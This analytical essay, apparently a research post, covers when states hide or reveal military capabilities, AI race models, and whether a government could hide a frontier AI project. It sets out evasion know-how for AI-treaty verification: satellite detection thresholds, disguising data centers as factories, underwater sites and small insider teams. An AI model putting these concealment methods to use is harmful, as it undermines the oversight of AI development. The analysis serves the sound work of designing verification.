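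The Soviet Union could not reveal Biopreparat without admitting that it was breaking a treaty, and South Africa risked isolation or retaliation if anyone discovered its nuclear bombs. But states also hide weapons that no treaty forbids, even from rivals they want to deter.

### What a state loses by showing

Most weapons still work after the enemy learns about them, but the "clandestine capabilities" that Green and Long write about may not. Their example is an alleged American effort to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. If North Korea learned which weaknesses the Americans were exploiting, it could fix them. The United States could claim this ability without explaining how it works, but North Korea might think it was bluffing. A demonstration would be more convincing, but it would also help North Korea find the weaknesses.

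Green and Long think the choice depends on whether the state has other ways to do the same job and whether the rival could respond effectively. In a longer article, *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), they conclude that in a long peacetime competition, states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and the rival may be unable to counter it.

In two cases from the 1980s, the United States made opposite choices about secrecy. According to East German intelligence sources, it had a program called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. It kept quiet about the weaknesses involved, which the Soviet Union could probably have fixed fairly easily. But after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted radio conversations to prove that Moscow was lying about the incident. The release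 revealed that the United States could listen to Soviet air defense, but it had other means of listening, and new codes and procedures would have been expensive for a slow-moving Soviet bureaucracy.

In the 1960s the US Navy became very good at following early Soviet missile submarines, which had to sail fairly close to the American coast because their missiles had short ranges (Holmes 2020, *Article Review 145*). American leaders might have gained political leverage by revealing this ability to Moscow, but they kept it secret because the Soviet Union could respond by building quieter submarines. A spy ring eventually gave the secret away, the Soviet Union took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of the capability.

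The leaders' fear was therefore justified, but secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union from guarding against what it suspected. When longer-range missiles allowed its submarines to roam more widely, it kept them in "bastions" near home, where aircraft, ships and shore-based missiles could protect them. Holmes attributes this to better Western antisubmarine warfare, and a U.S. Naval Institute article (1985) attributes it to both that and changes in the American strategic threat. The countermeasure American leaders feared most, quiet submarines, took a long time to appear. The foreword to Cote's history of antisubmarine warfare dates truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines to the mid-1980s.

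David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised the risk of technological diffusion in *Correspondence* (2020), a published exchange with Green and Long. A demonstration can help other states copy a capability as well as counter it. Green and Long's two criteria barely cover copying. A state with a substitute may safely lose an advantage over one rival, yet still regret teaching the technology to several others. The danger is probably greatest when the hard part is knowing that something can be done, and smaller when a copy would need factories and skills that few countries have.

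Secrecy may also make a weapon less useful in war than its technical performance suggests, because it keeps information from a government's own officials and commanders. The United States restricts its most sensitive programs to short lists of people, and even the few officials who can see all of the Defense Department's programs may not know about those of the intelligence agencies. Players in classified war games sometimes have to assume that a secret weapon works without learning what it does, and one American war-gamer called such weapons "magic pixie dust". Commanders who know so little about a weapon cannot plan how to use it. Holmes adds that a weapon may perform badly, or not at all, if its users never practice with it under realistic conditions.

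### Showing part of it

Holmes also objects that a state can show part of a capability and hide the rest. For example, it can let rivals know that its missile can hit a ship from a certain distance while keeping the missile's sensors and guidance secret.

The United States apparently disclosed its stealth aircraft program only in part. In the early 1980s, French intelligence obtained documents showing which Western technologies the KGB was trying to steal, and the Americans allegedly used them to decide what false information to supply. A main planner of the deception says that the Pentagon released misleading material on stealth. The Soviet Union learned that stealth worked but did not learn enough to defeat it, and in 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a working Soviet countermeasure. Green and Long suggest that this partial disclosure may have strengthened deterrence. That is possible, but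 the lack of a countermeasure shows only that the disclosure did little harm.

*Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) treats disclosure as a way to influence a rival's spending. A state hides a program to delay the rival's response, but it may reveal one to provoke a response that wastes the rival's resources. An article in War on the Rocks gives the example of American Cold War bombers, which exploited the Soviet military's emphasis on air defense. Mahnken suggests that the Pentagon could even reveal canceled projects that were technical dead ends, in the hope that a rival will pursue them or pay to defend against them.

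Mahnken's criteria for choosing what to reveal partly match Green and Long's. He asks how quickly a rival could counter the capability and with how much effort. He also asks how important the rival thinks the capability is, how the rival's bureaucracy would react, and how soon the state revealing it could take the next step. The last question matters a great deal when a technology is advancing fast, because a state that will soon replace its best system loses little by showing the current one, even if rivals can copy it.

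Bluffing is harder to recommend. Mahnken argues that the United States should sometimes hint at capabilities it does not have, to make rivals less confident. Khrushchev tried this in the late 1950s by boasting about missile production, and his boasts helped bring on the American missile buildup. Bluffs also make true disclosures less believable. Mahnken himself advises Americans to be skeptical of Chinese and Russian weapons that look too good to be true.

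### Revealing a weapon in a crisis

Scholars have usually thought that states should keep their secrets in a crisis, because they may soon need them in a war. On this view, Green and Long's argument for disclosure applies mainly to long periods of peace. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu (2024), in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, disagree. Their study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, models a crisis between an aggressor and a defender who are unsure of each other's strength. They find three reasons for revealing a secret weapon during the crisis:

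- to replace direct military pressure, by making the rival think again about its chances in a war
- to restrain a rival that is willing to take big risks
- to make up for setbacks in a smaller war elsewhere, which might otherwise lead the rival to underestimate the state's forces.

One reason to reveal a weapon during a crisis is that the crisis often ends within weeks, while a rival may need years to develop a countermeasure. The state can therefore gain political leverage from the weapon before it loses its military value. But a state in a crisis also has an obvious motive to bluff and little time to prove that it isn't bluffing. Jensen and colleagues used a formal model partly because most states hide or exaggerate their military power, which makes the historical record uneven. Their results therefore show when disclosure would make sense for a rational government, but not how often governments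 have disclosed capabilities or whether doing so worked.

### When to use up a secret

A state that hides a capability must also decide how long to wait before using it. Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, noticed that double agents, broken codes and new weapons all present this problem. Using any of them may expose it, so the owner has to choose between using it now and saving it for something more important. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, extended the model to tools for breaking into a rival's computers. They define its main terms as follows:

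- **Stakes** are what the owner stands to gain by using the capability now. The owner knows the current stakes, but for the future it knows only how likely different stakes are.
- **Persistence** (P) is the probability that the capability will still work in the next period if the owner does not use it now.
- **Stealth** (S) is the probability that it will still work in the next period if the owner does use it now.

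The best policy is to set a threshold and use the capability whenever the stakes reach it. Let q be the chance that they reach it in a given year and G the average stakes when they do. The discount factor, w, is the value today of a gain of 1 next year. The value of holding the capability, V, is then:

V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

The first part covers years in which the owner uses the capability, gains G, and may be able to use it again. The second covers years in which the owner waits and hopes that it survives. Solving for V gives:

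V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)]

Suppose a fair die sets each year's stakes, from 1 to 6, and w is 0.9. In most of their examples, Axelrod and Iliev assume the owner has some chance of using the capability again, but a weapon that works only by surprise may be usable just once, in which case S is zero. The table gives V for each threshold at three levels of persistence, with the best threshold in bold.

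| Use it when the roll is at least | P = 1 | P = 0.9 | P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.00 | 3.08 | 1.60 |
| 5 | **4.58** | 3.99 | 2.62 |
| 4 | 4.55 | **4.20** | 3.23 |
| 3 | 4.29 | 4.11 | 3.53 |
| 2 | 3.92 | 3.85 | **3.60** |
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |

If an unused capability always survives, its owner should wait for a roll of 5 or 6, which takes three years on average. If it survives each year with probability 0.9, the owner should use it on a 4 or higher, which takes two years on average. If the probability is 0.5, the owner should use it on a 2 or higher. A rival whose secret is likely to last therefore keeps it hidden longest, which is one reason not to take silence as proof of weakness.

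The wait gets longer if a few events matter much more than the rest, as they do in international politics. If the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner of a permanent secret should hold out for the 32, which takes six years on average. Unlike high persistence, which lengthens the wait, high stealth shortens it, because an owner who can use a capability repeatedly has less reason to save it.

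Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. They argue that its makers had to use it soon because it relied on four previously unknown software flaws, any of which someone else might find. But by their own figures, other people independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent of such flaws in two web browsers over three years. Even at 5 percent, there would be about an 81 percent chance that nobody else would find any of four independent flaws in three years. Stuxnet may have had a short useful life for other reasons, such as changes to the plant's equipment, but the number of flaws alone does not show that it did. The high stakes and the worm's high stealth, which kept it undetected for 17 months, better explain its early use.

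China's restriction of rare-earth exports in 2010 better illustrates the harm of acting too soon. China controlled 97 percent of world exports of these materials, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. It halted exports during a dispute over a fishing captain whom Japan had detained, and Japan released him within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved this leverage for a more important dispute, because other countries had been content to depend on Chinese exports until then. That seems right if Chinese leaders understood how other countries would react, but they may have expected the dependence to continue.

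The model has practical lessons for a state watching a rival. Axelrod warned in 1979 that leaders may be most overconfident in their predictions just when the stakes become large. A rival that saves its surprises for important occasions will look predictable on all the others. He also suggested that better observation technology could increase the potential for surprise and deception. If a government trusts its sensors, a rival has a good way to feed it false information.

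But the model covers only the owner's decision and leaves out what the target does when it suspects a secret. Axelrod and Iliev say a fuller version should include both sides.

### Secret arming and the risk of war

In the standard theory of bargaining between states, war harms both sides, so both would do better with a deal that reflects their chances in a fight. They may fail to reach one if either misjudges the other's strength, so a strong state seems to have a good reason to show its capabilities.

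In a 2008 model by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori, states can arm in private before they bargain and then choose whether to disclose the result. According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), Meirowitz and Sartori find that states keep their capabilities private to get better bargains, even when this makes war more likely. A rival that knew a state was weak could offer it very little, but a rival that doesn't know has to make a better offer or risk fighting a stronger opponent than it expected. Andrew Kydd's related model suggests that states with a reputation for weakness are the most likely to arm in private.

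Because this account of secrecy does not depend on countermeasures, it applies to ordinary weapons that would work just as well if everyone knew about them, which Green and Long's argument does not cover. But it holds only if the state can bargain later without revealing its strength, which may be difficult if it has to threaten to use its weapons to get what it wants.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro showed in 2014 how secrecy could lead to preventive war, meaning an attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger. In their model, a state decides whether to make a military investment that would greatly shift the balance of power. If its rival can see the investment clearly, the state does not make it for fear of attack, and peace holds. If the rival might miss it, the state may arm in secret, hoping to finish before the rival notices. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive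 evidence, and sometimes it attacks a state that was not arming. Their example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Syria's reactor resembles a secret investment that the rival noticed in time.

Both models imply that secrecy can cause wars. States in Meirowitz and Sartori's model hide their weapons to get a better deal, while a state in Debs and Monteiro's model hides its program so that its rival will not destroy it. The second motive matters only if the rival could stop the program by attacking, without unacceptable losses. A state with a large nuclear arsenal has much less reason to fear such an attack, though it may still fear sabotage or sanctions. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, preventive war depends more on how soon the stronger state thinks a rival will finish than on whether the rival is arming. A state may therefore gain more by hiding its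 progress than by hiding the program's existence.

### Secrecy in a technology race

Secrecy can also affect how much care states take with a dangerous technology. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between zero and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI works safely equals the winner's safety level, and if it doesn't work safely, it causes a disaster.

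Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compare the risk of disaster when teams know different amounts about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams, with e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give no risk if neither team knows even its own capability. The risk is one in three if each team knows only its own, which is the case closest to a race between secret programs, and five in twelve, or about 42 percent, if both capabilities are public.

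In a race between two teams, publicity increases the danger because a leader that knows its rival is close cuts corners to stay ahead. If capabilities are secret, a team cuts corners only if it knows that it is weak, and it then wins only if the other team is even weaker.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information generally increases the danger, but not always. With two teams, and with both e (how much a team minds losing) and μ (how much skill matters relative to cutting corners) at 0.5, the risk is 78 percent if capabilities are private and 67 percent if they are public. Openness is safer here because the teams mind losing less and cutting corners matters more than skill.

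Emery-Xu and colleagues think the original model makes the winner too certain. In their model, two states compete, and the one that performs better is more likely to win but can still lose. They call the strength of this effect decisiveness, m. A state whose performance exceeds its rival's by d wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−md)). A lead of 0.1 gives it about a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6, and more than 99 percent when m is 50.

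They find that public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. If luck matters a lot, a state gains little by cutting corners, so openness mostly helps by showing some states that they are too far apart for a race to be worthwhile. In the case they plot, with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information becomes more dangerous once m passes 6. The difference can be very small, however. For the extreme case in which the better performer always wins, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49.5 percent under both conditions, with the same μ and enmity.

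The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that close rivals who can see each other's capability take more risks when they care a lot about winning and a small lead settles the race. Both also find that states are safest when they don't even know their own capability, though a government could hardly choose this as a policy. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that if the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster, both states take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

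Scientists published important results on fission while it was still very uncertain whether an atomic bomb could be built. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. American scientists began to conceal their results around 1940, when success looked more likely. Fear of a hidden German program pushed the Americans to hurry. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

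Emery-Xu and colleagues' other historical examples are less convincing. They blame the American missile buildup after 1957 on private information, because Khrushchev boasted of missiles he never demonstrated in large numbers. They suggest that the United States might have held back if the Soviet Union had proved its claims. But Sputnik was a public demonstration, and it made Americans compete harder. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat Sputnik separately, as a race in which the two sides were close, yet many Americans at the time thought their country was far behind. The missile and space examples also mostly show how much effort states put into a race, while their model is about how much safety states give up.

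*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also links racing to certainty. It models two states that could develop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If the states know what capability superintelligence requires, the outcome is almost fixed in advance, which may encourage a confident leader to race, whereas neither can be sure of winning if they don't know. The model cannot show whether secrecy would make a racing state slightly more or less careful, because its only choices are a complete pause and a race with an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe.

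Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races under different conditions, but neither group lets states choose what to reveal. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention that even a proof of concept can attract more competition, which favors hiding it, but that a state may also demonstrate a capability to discourage rivals, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their hydrogen bomb tests in 1952 and 1953. Their results suggest that a state with a very large lead has the most to gain from proving it, because a distant rival may give up. A state that is only slightly ahead has more reason to keep quiet.

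## Could a government hide a frontier AI project today?

A government that wants to hide its AI capability from other states also has to hide the work of developing it. It could run such a covert AI project in a secret data center, or use a known data center and lie about what the chips there are doing. Satellites can help rivals find a secret data center, but they can't show what the chips in a known one are computing.

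Most public evidence on classified AI work concerns governments buying and running commercial models. So far, none of it shows a government secretly training its own frontier model.

### Classified AI work in the United States

On May 22, 2026, the New York Times reported that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy AI chips for the CIA, the National Security Agency and other American spy agencies. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Congress still had to approve the money, but the administration was already redirecting $800 million to get computing capacity sooner. Part of the $9 billion would pay for sites with enough electricity and liquid cooling for Nvidia's newest chips.

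Key4biz's *Chip AI, la Casa Bianca prepara 9 miliardi per l'intelligence*, an Italian summary of the Times report, explains that spy agencies need the chips to run commercial models such as ChatGPT on their own isolated machines, because they can't connect their classified networks to the internet. The agencies did not have enough advanced chips to test or use the latest versions.

The same chips could also train a model, and the sum could buy many of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Google Omaha* that Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, cost $9.0 billion and holds about 199,000 H100-equivalents (each is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). The spy agencies would get less computing power for the same money, since classified sites need much stricter security and Google designs its own chips, but $9 billion could still buy tens of thousands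 of H100-equivalents.

But the agencies' recent behavior suggests that they have no secret frontier model. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic, a leading American developer, a supply-chain risk, yet the White House let the NSA keep using an advanced Anthropic model. The Next Web reports that the NSA had no alternative. An agency with a better model of its own would hardly have needed the exception. This is only indirect evidence, because one part of a government may not know what another part has.

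Companies announce some classified AI work themselves. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan to run a commercial AI cloud inside secure data centers for American intelligence and defense customers. Other details come out through lawsuits. The Intercept, a news site, sued for the records behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which covers the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The American government evidently finds it hard to hide projects that need private contractors and new money, although the best-hidden projects would not appear among these examples.

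### Chinese military computing and a secret machine

The evidence on China's military comes largely from documents that the military published. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents from the People's Liberation Army over three years. It finds that the military is acquiring advanced American chips and buying AI models that were trained on American chips or distilled from American models, meaning trained on the outputs of those stronger models.

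These documents are good evidence that the Chinese military wants AI and buys much of it from outside suppliers. They provide little evidence about any covert AI project, which would probably get its chips without a public tender.

Other reports make stronger claims on weaker evidence. Strider, a company that sells intelligence to businesses and governments, describes a Chinese network of more than 250 AI data centers and 856 organizations driving the country's AI development, many with ties to the military or to defense contractors. The Washington Times (2025) cites Strider's work on an underwater computing center off Hainan, whose main participants reportedly have such ties. But the center was supporting chat assistants based on DeepSeek's models. A company with military ties can still run an ordinary commercial service, so the ties alone don't show a secret military project.

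The most detailed account of a hidden Chinese program is a December 2025 Reuters report that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells such machines, and export controls keep them out of China. According to Reuters, the team included former ASML engineers, some of whom used false names at work. They finished the prototype in early 2025, but it had not yet produced working chips when Reuters published its report. The government aimed for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

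The account relies on unnamed sources, so outsiders can't check most of it. If it is right, China kept a large and complex machine out of the news for most of a year, although foreign intelligence agencies may have known about it. A working machine would also make China's computing capacity harder to estimate, because foreign suppliers would have fewer records of the chips.

### Following the chips

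AI chips are traceable because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026), a study of how countries could enforce an AI treaty, uses Epoch AI's data to estimate how many chips have not been traced to a specific owner. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

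Analysts can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. The large data centers in Epoch AI's catalog hold only 15 percent of the world's frontier chips, though Epoch AI did not try to catalog smaller data centers.

Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the remaining chips, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit holds only if the hidden project uses untraced chips, and a government could also borrow or seize chips from a company known to own them, which no sales record would show.

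Smuggling makes chip sales records less reliable, because they may show only the first buyer. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That would be enough for a very large covert AI project if one buyer had them all, but they more likely went to many buyers, most of whom wanted them for ordinary business.

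The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, shows why it is hard to trace who ends up with AI chips. C4ADS looked at purchases by Chinese universities and found that one of the universities also supplied a ship design institute belonging to a state-owned defense manufacturer. A university is a plausible buyer of AI chips, and a check that stops there will miss the organizations it supplies. American rules list warning signs for resellers and require exporters to trace the final user, but C4ADS still finds gaps in enforcement and calls for stricter checks on middlemen.

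Smuggling mainly hides chips from the exporting country. The Chinese government can also buy chips made in China, and its rivals can't inspect the factories or read their order books.

### Buildings, cooling and electricity

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, which has to leave the building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the cooling equipment changes with the size of the site:

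| Site (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Typical cooling | How it looks from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual for a building of about 2,000 square meters |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units | A 12-meter shipping container |

In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A row of cooling towers on a small building is therefore suspicious.

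Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find a site above about 10 megawatts (MW) if nobody is trying to hide it. Their main test used a program by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings in satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which used 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

This is very thin evidence. A program that finds about half of all small sites could still miss four out of four by chance. A perfect score on the larger sites is also weak evidence unless there were many of them. Even if the program had found 20 out of 20, it might still miss one in seven. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold depends on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

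Finding a data center in a whole country is also harder than recognizing one in a picture, because a search program has to rule out millions of ordinary buildings. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of ten million would produce 10,000 false leads. Epoch AI, which combines satellite images with permits and news reports, warns that some data centers are too obscure for it to discover. According to 404 Media, Epoch thinks many sites below 100 MW could add up to significant computing power. A 100 MW site is ten times the size at which Clymer's program began to miss sites.

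The threshold will also allow more computing over time, because newer chips do more work per watt. By Epoch AI's estimates, Google's Omaha site used about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in September 2026 and will use about 0.44 in the third quarter of 2028. At those rates, a 10 MW site can hold about 8,000 H100-equivalents now and 23,000 in 2028.

Electricity records can help reveal a hidden data center, since data centers use power at a steady rate day and night, while most offices and shops do not. But many other sites also have a steady load, including ordinary data centers and cryptocurrency mines. Researchers in 2023 estimated there were between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, probably an undercount. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some of which can use up to 500 MW. A rival would also need the power company's cooperation, which a government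 hiding a project is unlikely to allow.

### What a hidden site could train

Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government actively disguising the work could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. They acknowledge that researchers have barely studied active concealment, so this range is a judgment.

A site at the top of the range could train a model much faster than one at the bottom. Researchers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 of them a second in theory and perhaps 4 × 10^14 in real training. At that speed, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about three days to perform 10^25 operations, and 10,000 would need about a month. Reaching 10^27 would take the larger site about nine and a half months and the smaller one about eight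 years. The treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, so a hidden site could easily exceed the strictest limit but would struggle to exceed the loosest.

A hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about half the size of Google's Omaha data center. It could train a powerful model, but a government would need several such sites or a much larger one to match the biggest American developers.

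A government might not need a secret site, because a civilian data center could provide the same kind of cover that Biopreparat used. A training run for the military looks the same from outside as one for a chatbot. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative. If outsiders are unsure who uses an American company's data center in Nebraska, they will know even less about one in inland China.

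No treaty currently limits how much AI computing a state may have, so a government has little reason to hide its data centers. It can build them openly through a state-backed company and keep only the model secret. The research on hidden sites is more relevant to a future treaty than to the present.

IFP, an American policy institute, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor a rival's AI computing without its cooperation. The agencies may already have some secret methods for doing this.

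### Underwater data centers

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, ask whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. They estimate that the site would need 150 to 200 MW. Existing submarine cables can carry much more than that. Seawater would cool the site easily, without cooling towers.

Repairs would be the hardest part of running an AI cluster underwater. Microsoft kept a sealed capsule with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and fewer than 1 percent of the servers failed. But the capsule had no AI chips and used only 240 kilowatts. At that power, a 150 MW site would need 625 capsules. On land, technicians often have to unplug and clean the connections between AI chips by hand. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected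 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions grow in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. A state could install many spare parts and connections, but Teague and colleagues expect severe delays even then.

An underwater site would be hard to find once it was running. Satellites could probably detect its heat only in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones would work slightly better, but the people listening might not be able to identify the sound.

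Construction would be much more visible. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and the shipyards that build them would be the obvious place to make hundreds of pressure vessels. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the right kind of power cable, and commercial ships normally broadcast their positions. A state could turn off its ships' transmitters, though this might attract attention. China has the shipyards, and it also has an innocent explanation because a Chinese company already runs commercial underwater data centers.

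Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely choose an underground site or disguise a data center as a factory. That seems right, because a factory that already uses hundreds of megawatts would account for both the power lines and the heat, and technicians could walk in to make repairs.

### How long can the staff keep a secret?

People can reveal a project that satellites miss. They may defect, talk to journalists or spy for a rival, and it can also be a clue when scientists stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. This clue is weaker for AI because the leading companies already keep much of their research to themselves.

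The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He wanted to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. For a group of constant size, his formula for the chance of exposure is:

L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

N is the number of people who know the secret, t is the number of years, and p is each person's chance of exposing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them does so in a year. The formula uses this as a constant yearly rate of exposure to calculate the chance of at least one exposure within t years.

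Grimes corrected the paper later in 2016. In the original version, the total chance of exposure could fall as members of the group died, which is impossible because an exposed secret can't become secret again. The proper method is to add up the risk year by year as the group shrinks. The correction doesn't change the results for a group of constant size.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: the NSA surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed, faulty forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. He used the lowest of the three rates, about four in a million per person per year. The table shows the chance of exposure within five years at that rate, and at rates ten times lower and ten times higher.

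| Exposures per million insiders per year | 2,000 insiders | 100,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4% | 18% |
| 4 (Grimes) | 4% | 81% |
| 40 | 32% | 99% |

By Grimes's figures, a government could probably keep a project of 2,000 people secret for five years, but not one of 100,000. A government hiding an AI project would therefore do better to use a small team of researchers in a data center whose other employees don't know what the team is running.

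The formula understates the risk of exposure for large groups. The part in square brackets can't exceed 1, so even a group of a billion people would have only a 63 percent chance of exposure in its first year. If each person's risk adds to the others', the chance for 100,000 insiders over five years is 86 percent instead of 81. For 2,000 insiders, the two methods give the same result.

The leak rate is a much bigger problem. Grimes estimated it from three secrets that all leaked, which makes it too high because nobody can include the secrets that never came out. He also used generous estimates of how many people knew each secret, which makes it too low, and nobody knows which error is larger. The three cases also involved conduct that many insiders would have thought wrong, whereas the staff of a military AI project may believe they are protecting their country, as some of Biopreparat's scientists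 did.

Biopreparat provides a check on Grimes's formula. Davis's figures for the company and the defense ministry's own sites imply that the program had about 65,000 people at its height. With that many insiders for 15 years, the formula gives a 97 percent chance of exposure, yet the first major defector left only in 1989, about 15 years after the company began. The real number of insiders was smaller, because the program had fewer people in its early years and told many of them little. A rival that counted every employee as a possible source would have been far too confident of hearing about the program.

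The formula also does not distinguish between a newspaper story and a spy's report. More than 100,000 people worked on the American atomic bomb in the Second World War, and the public learned of the project only when the United States used the bomb in 1945. But Soviet intelligence already had sources inside the project. A covert AI project could likewise stay out of the newspapers for years while a rival's intelligence agency knew about it.

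### How much computing could China divert?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made the most explicit public estimate of how large a covert AI project could be. The estimate is part of *Plan A*, a 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to trace all AI chips and move them into data centers that both sides can inspect. The group's supplement on covert projects assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out its side of the plan. It estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could then acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

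"Unambiguous" is an important condition because the United States might well have suspicious satellite images or a defector's story and still be unable to prove that China was cheating. The dispute over Sverdlovsk showed that good evidence can stay ambiguous for more than a decade.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the scenario, gives a simpler version, in which inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips and China might hide 1.5 percent of its own computing. The supplement's range, by contrast, is a share of the world's computing. On the current figures that Koopmanschap and Barten use, 1.5 percent of the chips attributed to China is about 17,000, while 1.4 percent of the world's total is about 280,000, or a quarter of all the chips attributed to China.

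The forecasters expect the world to have much more computing by the time of the deal. Their median estimate for the hidden project is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that the United States finds it. In one branch of the scenario, the project has about 500,000 in 2029, when the world has about 200 million. That is a quarter of a percent of the total, but two and a half times the computing at Google's current Omaha site.

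The estimate depends on judgment at nearly every step. In its suggestions for further work on *Plan A*, the group calls its model of covert projects a best guess. Its members had different intuitions while writing it and remain substantially uncertain.

### Would a small project fall behind?

The AI Futures Project thinks a covert AI project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would progress slowly, because researchers need computing power to run experiments as well as to train the final model. In the scenario, legal developers use about half of their 200 million H100-equivalents for AI research, which is about 200 times the hidden project's total. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group concluded that the hidden project would need more than a decade to become dangerous.

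But a hidden project can use other people's ideas. *Plan A* requires companies to publish their research, while regulators decide which methods are too dangerous to use. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that a cheater could use all the banned methods at once and gain a big advantage almost immediately. The forecasters reply that some advances don't spread easily, such as large collections of training tasks, software written for particular chips, and methods that work only with a great deal of computing power. They want regulators to steer companies toward these advances, but a company that finds a simple and powerful idea can't make it hard to copy.

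Better methods also reduce the computing that a given capability needs. If the requirement halved every year, a project with a 200th of the leaders' computing could do in less than eight years what they can do today. If it fell by two-thirds every year, the project would need less than five. The leaders would be further ahead by then, but a project that only has to reach a fixed level of danger doesn't need to catch up. The forecasters' figure of more than a decade therefore depends on the treaty, which limits progress in methods and lets the legal developers advance mainly by adding chips. Without a treaty, the same hidden project might become dangerous much sooner.

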